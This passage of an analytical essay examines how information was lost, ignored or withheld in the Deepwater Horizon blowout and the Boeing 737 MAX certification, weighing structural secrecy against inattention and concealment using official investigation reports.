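BP had both the failed test result and an expert competent to interpret it, but in six weeks nobody there connected the two. Inattention is therefore again a better explanation than structural secrecy. The inattention is harder to excuse because BP already distrusted Gagliano's work. Its engineers had complained that he left tests until the last minute, and BP had asked Halliburton to replace him, but it did not check his work more closely in the meantime.

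BP received the "SEVERE" gas-flow warning after the casing had started to go in, and in a form that its engineers were unlikely to notice. Structure contributed, because the model's author did not know what BP had decided and the people who made the decision did not study his model. But Gagliano and Walz discussed channelling before the cement job, so BP knew about the general problem and accepted it.

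### Evidence that Halliburton destroyed

Halliburton did conceal evidence, but after the blowout. According to the US Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence*, the company set up an internal group in May 2010 to examine the blowout. Its cementing technology director had an employee simulate the cement job with six centralizers and with 21. The simulations showed little difference. The director told the employee to destroy the results, and he did. In June, a more experienced employee repeated the comparison and reached the same conclusion. The director told him to delete his work too, and he eventually did. Investigators could not recover the original files.

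These results would have weakened one of Halliburton's main arguments against BP, which was that BP had used only six centralizers. Halliburton was still making that argument in its statement that October, four months after the second set of simulations. It pleaded guilty in September 2013. DW's *Halliburton 'guilty' in BP spill* (2013) gives the sentence as a $200,000 fine, the legal maximum, and three years' probation. The judge noted that Halliburton had reported the deletions itself and had made substantial efforts to recover the data.

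The guilty plea is a good reason to be sceptical of explanations that Halliburton never supported with witnesses, including its claim that the 13 April test was a laboratory mistake. The plea does not prove that Halliburton deliberately withheld the foam tests before the blowout, because the deleted simulations were about centralizers, and by May 2010 the company faced a threat of liability that it had not faced in February.

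## Plans and lessons that did not reach the rig crew or the regulator

Four months before the Macondo blowout, another Transocean crew came close to the same accident. On 23 December 2009, the crew of the rig Sedco 711 in the North Sea was replacing drilling mud, the heavy fluid that holds back oil and gas, with lighter seawater. The crew had tested the well's only other barrier and judged it sound. That barrier then failed, and mud spilled onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time.

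According to the main report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, an internal Transocean presentation about the near miss warned that a barrier can fail after passing a test. On 14 April 2010 the company sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. Neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon, whose crew was six days away from the same operation. Transocean later argued that the near miss was irrelevant to the Gulf of Mexico. The Commission's investigators disagreed and criticised the company for not telling the crew about "crucial lessons" from a similar incident.

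The failure to pass on lessons was probably structural. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, describes two earlier events on Transocean's rigs abroad in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). In both, gas had forced fluid out of the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig. Transocean found that its crews' practice had departed from company policy but did not correct this across the company. The Board attributed this partly to Transocean's decentralised organisation. There is no sign that anyone wanted to keep the North Sea lesson from crews in the Gulf.

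The Deepwater Horizon's crew also had its own warning on 8 March 2010, when it was slow to respond to a kick, an unwanted flow of oil or gas into the well. BP had an electronic system for finding the causes of such incidents and tracking repairs, but the Chemical Safety Board found that BP did not use it for either purpose after the slow response. This was inattention, since BP knew about the kick and had a way to learn from it. The crew had recovered from several problems at Macondo, and the Board suggests that these recoveries may have made success seem inevitable. On 20 April, oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour before anyone on the rig recognised a kick.

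### How the plan reached the rig

The Deepwater Horizon's last job at Macondo was temporary abandonment, which meant sealing the well so that a cheaper rig could later prepare it for production. BP wanted the crew to fit a lockdown sleeve, which holds the top of the casing in place, before leaving. This would save about five and a half days of later rig time and more than $2 million.

BP decided to fit the sleeve last so that other work would not damage it. Fitting it required 100,000 pounds of force, which BP planned to get from the weight of about 3,000 feet of pipe hanging below the sleeve. To leave room for the pipe, the crew would have to set a cement plug unusually deep, and BP wanted to set it in seawater. The crew would therefore replace 8,367 feet of mud in the riser and the well with seawater before setting the plug. Until the plug was set, the cement at the bottom would be the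 only physical barrier in the well. The backup was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, which the crew would have to close in time.

The commission's investigators thought a few simple changes, such as fitting the sleeve earlier or using heavier pipe, would have avoided the extra risk. BP replied that its procedure was necessary, but it had set sleeves at two other Gulf wells with plugs only about half as deep. The investigators found no formal risk assessment of the plan or of BP's many changes to it.

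| Date in April 2010 | BP's plan |
|---|---|
| 12 | Plug 933 feet below the seabed; no negative pressure test |
| 14 | Plug 3,300 feet below the seabed; test after the plug is set, so it would check the plug and not the cement at the bottom |
| 15 | Test before the plug is set |
| 16 | Application to the regulator, with the test on a pipe called the kill line |
| 20 | A single test partway through replacing the mud |

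On 12 April Murry Sepulvado, one of the well site leaders who represented BP on the rig, had to ask Morel, the BP engineer, for a procedure because the crew was "in the dark". Another well site leader noticed that Morel's first draft had no negative pressure test. On 16 April BP sent the Transocean crew a written plan that still left out the test. On the morning of the blowout, the crew asked Guide, in Houston, how to run the test, and he said he would get back to them. Morel sent a note about three hours later, and the crew first saw the final procedure at an 11 am meeting.

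The note did not explain how to carry out the test. That afternoon, a drilling-fluids specialist at M-I SWACO, another contractor, gave the crew further written instructions after speaking to two BP employees by telephone. He had only a general knowledge of negative pressure tests. His procedure listed the types and volumes of fluid to pump, but on the test itself it contained little more than an instruction to conduct one.

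The Chemical Safety Board describes this as a gap between "work-as-imagined" by the people who design a well and "work-as-done" by the crew. Some gap is inevitable because no plan can cover every circumstance, but BP and Transocean did little to narrow it. BP said after the blowout that it had given "broad, operational guidelines" and expected the crew to follow its usual practice, but crews on the Deepwater Horizon had used at least six different procedures for the test since August 2007. At Macondo, Transocean did not enforce its policy of giving drillers written standing instructions, although one of its earlier accident investigations had recommended using them to highlight times when a well depended on a single barrier.

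The late changes resulted mainly from BP's failure to plan. BP had known the final depth of the well since 9 April and could have designed the procedure then. The division of work made the missing detail easier to overlook, because BP could assume that Transocean knew how to run the test while Transocean waited for BP's instructions. In 2008, BP considered specifying which company was responsible for each barrier but did not pursue the idea.

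### The negative pressure test

A negative pressure test lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. At Macondo, it was the only pressure test that could check the cement at the bottom. Two other tests that day had raised the pressure in higher parts of the well, and both had succeeded.

The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push mud out of the upper part of the well. It then closed a rubber seal in the blowout preventer around the drill pipe, so that the mud above no longer pressed on the well below. Next it opened a valve on the rig to release the trapped pressure, which is called bleeding. Once the pressure reached zero, the crew would close the valve and wait. The pressure would stay at zero if the cement was sound, but if it rose, something was probably entering the well.

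The crew could measure the pressure through the drill pipe or through the kill line, a narrow pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. The commission's investigators compared the two pipes to two straws in the same glass. With both open to the well, their readings should have matched.

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe pressure afterwards (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 pm | Bled the drill pipe, but could not get below 260 | Rose to 1,262 |
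| 5:26 pm | Bled the drill pipe to 0 | Rose to 773 before the crew bled it again |
| 5:53 pm | Bled the well through the kill line until the drill pipe read about 0 | Rose to 1,400 |
| About 7:15 to 7:45 pm | Watched the kill line, which stayed at 0 with no flow | Stayed at 1,400 |

A leaking seal, rather than failed cement, could explain the first result. At about 5:10 pm the crew saw the fluid level in the riser dropping, which meant the rubber seal was leaking. They tightened the seal and refilled the riser, and the level held. After that, a leak could no longer explain the rising pressure. All the companies now agree that the 1,400 psi reading meant the cement had failed.

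The kill line was probably blocked. To separate the mud from the seawater, the crew had pumped in 454 barrels of a thick fluid made from leftover material for plugging cracks in rock. BP chose this fluid because environmental rules allowed BP to dump it at sea once it had been through the well, which saved the cost of treating it as hazardous waste. M-I SWACO had warned BP that the fluid could congeal in narrow openings. The Chemical Safety Board found that the rig's pumps moved less seawater than the written procedure assumed, so some of the fluid stayed beside the entrance to the kill line instead of moving above it.

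Signs of this problem appeared earlier. When the crew closed the seal, the drill pipe pressure was about 700 pounds per square inch too high. Nobody seems to have calculated beforehand what the pressure should be, or how much fluid should come out when the crew bled the pipe. The second bleed produced about 15 barrels instead of the normal three to five.

The men accepted a theory they called the "bladder effect". According to BP witnesses, Transocean's Jason Anderson, who supervised the night crew on the rig floor, said that heavy mud above the rubber seal was pressing on it and raising the pressure below, and that "this happens all the time." Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said that the effect did not exist. Even if it had, bleeding the pipe would have removed the pressure. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes the BP witnesses' accounts,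 which agree with one another but come from employees of a company that had an interest in sharing the blame.

### What each of them knew

Unlike the students in the hidden-profile experiments, the BP well site leaders and the Transocean drilling crew already shared the most important fact, so the test itself was not a case of structural secrecy. They discussed the mismatch for about 80 minutes and had time to ask for help, but they misunderstood it, and nobody is known to have suggested that the well was leaking.

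BP's well site leaders changed shift during the test. Robert Kaluza, who was finishing, told BP investigators that he had trusted Anderson's experience. Donald Vidrine, who replaced him, kept asking about the pressure for so long that the crew found it funny. But he had taken part in about 50 of these tests and could not remember one failing, and he thought a steady 1,400 psi meant that no gas was rising. The Chemical Safety Board found that the two men understood the test differently and did not realise it. In 2016 Vidrine testified that he would probably have acted differently had he known what came out later, and some of that information had been lost between him and Kaluza, who did the same job for BP.

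BP's engineers onshore had expertise that could have helped, but the well site leaders did not need their approval to continue and did not ask for advice. Guide later said he would have expected a call. Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer in Houston, spoke to Vidrine at 8:52 pm, about an hour after the crew had accepted the test. Oil and gas had probably just begun to enter the well when they spoke.

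The accounts of this call differ. In an interview with BP in May 2010, Hafle recalled Vidrine saying that the day crew had botched the test and that nothing had come out of the kill line in the repeat test. In July, Hafle said Vidrine had also mentioned the pressure on the drill pipe, and that he had told Vidrine a properly arranged test could not produce both readings. Notes from Vidrine's interview also record that he mentioned the 1,400 reading. If the later version is right, Hafle recognised that something was wrong but accepted Vidrine's assurance. He had live data from the rig on his screen but did not know exactly what the crew had done. He was not Vidrine's manager, and neither man seems to have thought it was his job to check the result.

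Transocean's crew knew the rig and its equipment best but knew less about the particular well, and nobody had given the crew figures for a normal result. The crew also did not have the results of Halliburton's latest failed cement test, which had not reached BP either.

The mudlogger was worse informed. He worked for Sperry Sun, a Halliburton subsidiary, and BP relied on him as a second person watching for a kick. He sat in a windowless office about 15 feet from the rig floor and took no part in the discussion of the test. He assumed the test had succeeded because the crew went on to remove the rest of the mud. That evening the crew moved fluid between several tanks without telling him, which made real changes in the well harder to see. When he telephoned to ask why the pumps were starting in an unusual order, an assistant driller said, "we're just doing it like that," and hung up. After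 about 9:08 pm the crew sent the returning fluid overboard, so he could no longer properly measure the flow out of the well.

The mudlogger's isolation is the clearest example of structural secrecy on the rig that day. He had much the same data as the drillers but lacked the context he needed to use it. Rank may also have kept people from passing on information. He later said that the fluid transfers had made him uncomfortable but that he had not spoken up. The day-shift mudlogger had raised concerns, but the transfers continued.

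### What the regulator could see

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, knew about the deep plug. Its rules required the top of the plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed, so BP had to ask permission to put it deeper. BP applied on 16 April, and the agency approved the plan in less than 90 minutes.

MMS could check the proposed depth against its own rule. Judging whether the plan was safe was much harder, because safety also depended on the condition of the cement, the other barriers in the well and how carefully BP had assessed the risks. MMS did not require a negative pressure test and had no standard for how to do one. It also did not require operators to have a documented safety management programme. The commission's investigators concluded that MMS regulations barely addressed the causes of the blowout and that the agency's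 staff lacked the training and experience to evaluate the project's overall risk. The agency therefore relied on BP both to provide the facts and to decide which ones mattered, which is a severe form of Vaughan's information dependency.

BP's application included a negative pressure test but did not say clearly when the crew would do it. One reading is that the test would come before the crew replaced any mud in the well. The final plan put the test partway through replacing the mud, and BP did not tell the agency. Hafle noticed the difference on the afternoon of the blowout, after returning from a holiday, and called Kaluza. Kaluza woke Morel, who said that the team onshore had decided to "deviate" from the approved procedure.

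This was not structural secrecy, since BP knew how to amend its application and had sought approval for a similar change at another well in 2006. But it is hard to call it concealment, because the application was ambiguous and BP's engineers thought the new test was stricter. A notice might not have helped much anyway, since the agency had approved the riskier part of the plan, the deep plug, within an hour and a half.

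The application may even have helped mislead the crew. Under it, the test was to use the kill line, which was one reason Vidrine ordered the last test there. When nothing flowed for 30 minutes, he took this as confirmation that the well was secure. The crew had used the line BP had promised the regulator it would use, but still missed the leak.

### Management failure or structure

The commission's investigators traced all the technical failures at Macondo to management errors. They thought better management by BP and its contractors "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout". In their view, BP supervised its contractors poorly and changed its plans too late, and all three main companies failed to pass important information to people who could have used it.

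The Chemical Safety Board focused more on why the crew's decisions had seemed reasonable. It argued that the men were subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. They had heard that the cement job had gone well, they had seen an earlier pressure test succeed, and a respected colleague had offered an explanation for the odd reading. The Board also warned that some signs looked obvious only after months of analysis.

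The Board had better evidence than the commission on some points. The commission had no power to compel testimony, and its investigators finished less than a year after the blowout. The Board collected almost a million documents and could use Vidrine's testimony from 2016. But information about the accident remained divided between the companies long after the well stopped leaking. The Board had to go to court to make Transocean comply with its subpoenas, and it found that fear of legal liability had restricted what both BP and Transocean told investigators.

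Poor management better explains the failures in the plan and the test. BP could have settled the procedure earlier, assessed its risks and required a call to shore if the readings disagreed. The objection that this is hindsight only partly holds, because Vidrine doubted the reading at the time and several people recognised that it needed an explanation. Structural secrecy is the better explanation for the North Sea near miss, the mudlogger and the regulator's dependence on BP. In each of these cases, people lacked information that someone else had, and telling them to be more careful would not have provided it.

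The two explanations overlap because managers decide much of the structure. BP and Transocean could have agreed who would write the test procedure and who would tell the mudlogger about fluid transfers. MMS could not have fixed its own position as easily, because it would have needed different rules and more expert staff.

### Whether one firm would have avoided the gaps

If a single firm had done all the work, it would have avoided some of these problems. It could have used one procedure for the test and made one manager responsible for it. The mudlogger might have found it easier to challenge the drillers if they had all worked for the same company, though differences in rank would have remained.

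But many of the failures happened inside one company. Transocean did not pass the North Sea lesson to its own rig. BP did not properly learn from the March kick, and its two well site leaders did not share what they knew at the shift change. A single firm would also have depended on the same regulator. Most importantly, men from two companies saw the 1,400 reading together and misinterpreted it, so employing them all in one firm would probably not have changed the result.

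Combining the work would also have had a drawback, because an oil company that drilled only its own wells with its own crews would have seen far fewer well control events than Transocean. Transocean recorded 121 in 2009, including 71 kicks, on wells belonging to 32 operators, according to the Chemical Safety Board. This put it in a much better position to notice a pattern, but that could help the Deepwater Horizon only if the company told the rig's crew about it.

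## Certification delegated to the maker: Boeing, the FAA and the airlines

Like the offshore regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on the company it oversaw when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the new aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Both times a sensor gave false readings, and software that most pilots had never heard of responded by pushing the nose down.

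### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the existing 737, which sits low to the ground, so the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the nose was already high, extra thrust raised it further and could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column get lighter when it should have resisted them smoothly. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added software.

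The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight. It could then activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

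The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and MCAS activated on the next flight. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabilizer with two switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log, but not the stabilizer's movements or the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, so the captain could not have known what he was describing, and inattention does not fully explain what he left out.

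### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's own employees make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Boeing paid these employees, called authorized representatives, but in their certification work they had to represent the FAA. They could find that a design complied with FAA rules, and for many parts of the MAX they could also accept the plan for showing that it did.

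After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which is the best source on how the certification work was divided. JATR noted that most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to more experts. It did not think delegation was unsafe in itself, as long as the authority stays closely involved.

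The FAA was badly placed to do so. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing staff. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. They had to supervise Boeing's unit and also check the parts of the design that the FAA had kept for itself.

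The FAA delegated more of the certification as the project went on. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA, compiled a timeline, and The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* gives the main figures. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. JATR puts the initial share higher, at about 40%, but agrees that it grew. The safety documents for MCAS were among those that the FAA first kept and later delegated.

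The FAA also divided its own work. Certification engineers judged whether the design met the rules, and test pilots flew the aircraft. A separate Aircraft Evaluation Group considered how airline crews would operate it, and a board of FAA specialists evaluated the training those crews would need. JATR warned that the FAA's certification pilots and operational pilots may not know enough about each other's fields.

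Boeing's procedures told the employees who acted as FAA representatives to try to resolve problems inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented technical method, and then had to send Boeing a summary of the conversation. Some also felt pressure from managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of those who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Requiring concerns to pass through the company before they could reach the FAA was structural secrecy, and fear made it worse.

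### A stronger MCAS

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and let the system move the stabilizer further. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change in March 2016.

News of the change spread unevenly, as the inspector general's investigators later found.

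| Group | Role | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test pilots | Flew the aircraft during certification | Knew MCAS had become stronger |
| FAA certification engineers | Checked the design | Key engineers did not know |
| FAA training officials | Decided what pilots needed to learn | Did not know |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the change | Did not know MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
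| Airline pilots | Flew the aircraft in service | Mostly did not know MCAS existed |

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding about the engineers and training officials. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) quotes his conclusion that communication had been poor "both between Boeing and FAA, as well as within FAA". The FAA's test pilots had flown with the stronger MCAS, so Boeing had not kept the change from the whole agency. But what the pilots knew did not reach the engineers who were reviewing the system on paper.

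Those engineers could not easily have worked it out from Boeing's documents. Because Boeing certified the MAX as a modified version of an older aircraft, many of the documents were revisions of earlier ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or an early safety assessment to cover low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which arrived too late to influence the design.

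The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment told the inspector general that he did not know MCAS had become more powerful when he recommended handing its oversight to Boeing. Because the FAA had not been told about the change, it gave up its chance to look more closely. JATR believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis, and that this analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. That is a judgement about what might have happened, but it comes from specialists who knew how such reviews worked.

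The gaps inside Boeing are harder to attribute to deception. Teal said he had relied on the programme's engineers, who did not report to him: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". He had no obvious reason to knowingly approve a dangerous design, and an engineering chief not knowing how many sensors a system uses is a good example of structural secrecy.

Some people at Boeing saw the problem. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing colleagues, especially test pilots, dismissed these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft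 badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

The Boeing colleagues who heard this warning were competent to judge it, so the failure within the company was one of judgement. The House committee found no sign that the representative had told the FAA. The delegated structure mattered a great deal here because the representative was also supposed to watch for problems on the FAA's behalf. An engineer in an ordinary company who loses an argument with colleagues has perhaps done all that the job requires.

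Boeing's risk calculations would also have benefited from an outside check. To pass, a failure in the "hazardous" class could have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Under this method, a system could fail 1,000 times more often than the limit allowed and still count as compliant. JATR called this a non-standard way of showing compliance and thought Boeing had misapplied the guidance, which was meant for choosing flight tests.

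### Ten seconds against four

Boeing expected a pilot to deal with a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a fault before they respond, and the usual allowance for recognising it is one second. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could cope with.

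In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". As with the shuttle's boosters, "catastrophic" was an official category, and it was the most severe. Boeing explained in its hazard assessment that a pilot who reacted this slowly would be unable to regain control. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated the finding in at least six versions of an internal document about MCAS.

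At least four authorized representatives knew about the result. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA or that Boeing told airlines or pilots. Boeing said it did not have to submit the documents. The committee agreed that no rule required it to, but called the silence "inconceivable and inexcusable".

One slow response by one pilot is limited evidence, and Boeing may have seen it as an extreme case rather than a typical one. It should still have led Boeing to run more tests, because the pilot was a professional tester. An airline crew with no reason to expect a fault would probably take longer, particularly with several alarms sounding at once.

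The FAA also had evidence against its own guidance. JATR could find no studies to support the four seconds, and the three-second part dated from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies of pilots of small aircraft had found that some needed many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times than the guidance allowed. These studies were not secret, but nobody seems to have compared them with the guidance. Disclosure by Boeing would not necessarily have corrected this inattention at the FAA.

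The ten-second result is harder to classify. Boeing recorded it openly in its own files, and there is no evidence that anyone was told to hide it, which fits the structural reading. But the four representatives had a duty to the FAA and knew something it needed to know. They mostly pass Vaughan's test of whether people followed the rules, but only because the rules let Boeing treat its most worrying analysis as an internal matter.

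### Keeping pilots out of simulators

Boeing's dealings with airlines depended heavily on training costs. The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving between related aircraft. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, and Level B can be a lecture or a computer course. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B, which Teal called a "design objective". This would spare airlines the cost of simulator sessions.

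In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In July 2014, while the FAA was still questioning Boeing's assumptions about training, the company announced in a press release that pilots would not need a simulator course.

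MCAS put the plan at risk, so in mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe it. According to the minutes, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised it as a new function. They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim", an existing system that also moved the stabilizer automatically. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing later pointed out that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had even called it new.

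Boeing's defence is partly right. The House committee accepted that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and that the company "did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even some airlines". No senior officials attended the meeting. But its minutes are the best evidence that employees intended to steer the FAA's attention. They chose to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system because of the effect on cost and scrutiny, and one of the people who approved that description was meant to be acting for the FAA. JATR thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as new, since it differed in important ways from a system of the same name on a military tanker.

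Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed, which would at least have made pilots aware that MCAS existed. Boeing dropped the idea and used the existing speed trim warning instead.

Boeing then removed MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. Mark Forkner, its chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission in March 2016, within hours of the decision to make MCAS stronger. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official who agreed thought MCAS still had its original, weaker design. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

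Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later explained that the company did not want to burden pilots with information they didn't need. The problem of unread paperwork at NASA suggests there is a case for short manuals, but it is less convincing here because the employees who planned how to describe MCAS had written about costs and scrutiny. The omission also affected the FAA, whose training evaluation board, according to JATR, was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what pilots needed to know. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it expected to take about two hours on a computer.

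In May and June 2017, several foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training for their pilots. Emails show that Boeing's chief technical pilot strongly opposed it and talked at least one airline out of it. In March he had written that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require it, and in December he told a colleague how much money he was saving the company. The airlines relied on Boeing to tell them how much training its aircraft needed, though Boeing had a strong interest in the answer.

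### What pilots and airlines heard after the first crash

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings that could push the nose down. The FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day, telling crews what to do if this happened. Neither document mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had included a reference to it in a draft of the directive and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after several had asked about it, but did not make the message public.

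The bulletin and directive gave pilots a procedure but did not explain that MCAS could start again after the pilot had corrected it, or why. By then Boeing understood the connection well enough to write the bulletin, and the FAA had written down the name MCAS, so a lack of information cannot explain the omission. People who knew about the system decided to leave the explanation out, though their reasons are unclear.

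In December 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public at a House hearing the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The agency's decision is easier to understand if the crashes are spread over time. Fifteen crashes over, say, 30 years would average one every two years, and a fix that took a few months might have seemed quick enough. But the fleet was still small, so most of the predicted crashes would have fallen in later years, and the first had already happened after only 17 months of service. The second came three months after the estimate. The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft, yet its own analysts had produced a figure that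 airlines and passengers would surely have wanted to see.

The estimate did not circulate widely even within the FAA. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details. He also did not know about the ten-second test, although a public hearing had covered it weeks earlier. Organizational structure may explain why a senior official had not seen a technical analysis at the time, but not why he still didn't know the details a year later, after a second crash.

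The FAA only began its own detailed review of MCAS in January 2019. Several certification engineers told the inspector general that this was when they first fully understood how it worked. That month, Boeing argued that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid and that Level A training would be enough for the revised software. The FAA replied on 1 March that the changes might need more than Level A training. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

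### Concealment and structure

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". They cited the ten-second test and the company's failure to tell pilots about MCAS or to disclose that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet. But they conceded that it is "difficult to know" whether Boeing's treatment of the manuals and test data was intentional deception or poor judgement.

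The committee's senior Republicans disagreed, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to reconsider. The Department of Transportation OIG's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, gives them some support. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that the process did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough.

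Following the process is a weak defence if the process allowed a manufacturer to keep its hazard analysis to itself, but it does make a plot less likely as the main cause of the FAA's ignorance. People inside Boeing and the FAA missed facts that would have helped them do their own jobs, and structural secrecy explains this much better than deliberate concealment does. It explains why Teal did not know about the sensor, why the documents were scattered, and why engineers did not know what the FAA's own pilots had found.

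Concealment is more plausible where a candid answer to regulators or airlines would have cost Boeing money. The employees who met in 2013 expected a frank description of MCAS to bring more scrutiny, and chose a different description. Boeing also discouraged airlines from giving their pilots extra training. Neither choice depended on one department being unable to see what another was doing. The choices may still have been sincere, because many people at Boeing seem to have believed that MCAS was harmless and that any pilot could handle it. If they sincerely thought the information was unimportant, withholding it was a misjudgement rather than concealment, but that belief is difficult to separate from the money it saved Boeing.

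Structural secrecy cannot explain some of the conduct that congressional investigators reported, and better information would not always have been enough to prevent it. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure, even though the tests took place after both crashes, when everyone knew about MCAS and the importance of reaction times. Its staff also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

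### The cases against Forkner and Boeing

The criminal cases were mostly about what Forkner told the FAA's training officials, who relied on him for much of what they knew about the aircraft. When he asked them to remove MCAS from the manual in March 2016, he may not have known that Boeing had just made the system stronger. That November, he saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that listed the differences between the MAX and the previous 737.

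If Forkner learned of the change only in November, his earlier statements were a case of structural secrecy, because Boeing's engineers had not told the person who dealt with the training officials. His silence afterwards looks more like concealment, though that depends on whether he understood what he had seen.

In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Prosecutors acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the stronger MCAS. They did not consider the misconduct widespread or blame senior management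 for it.

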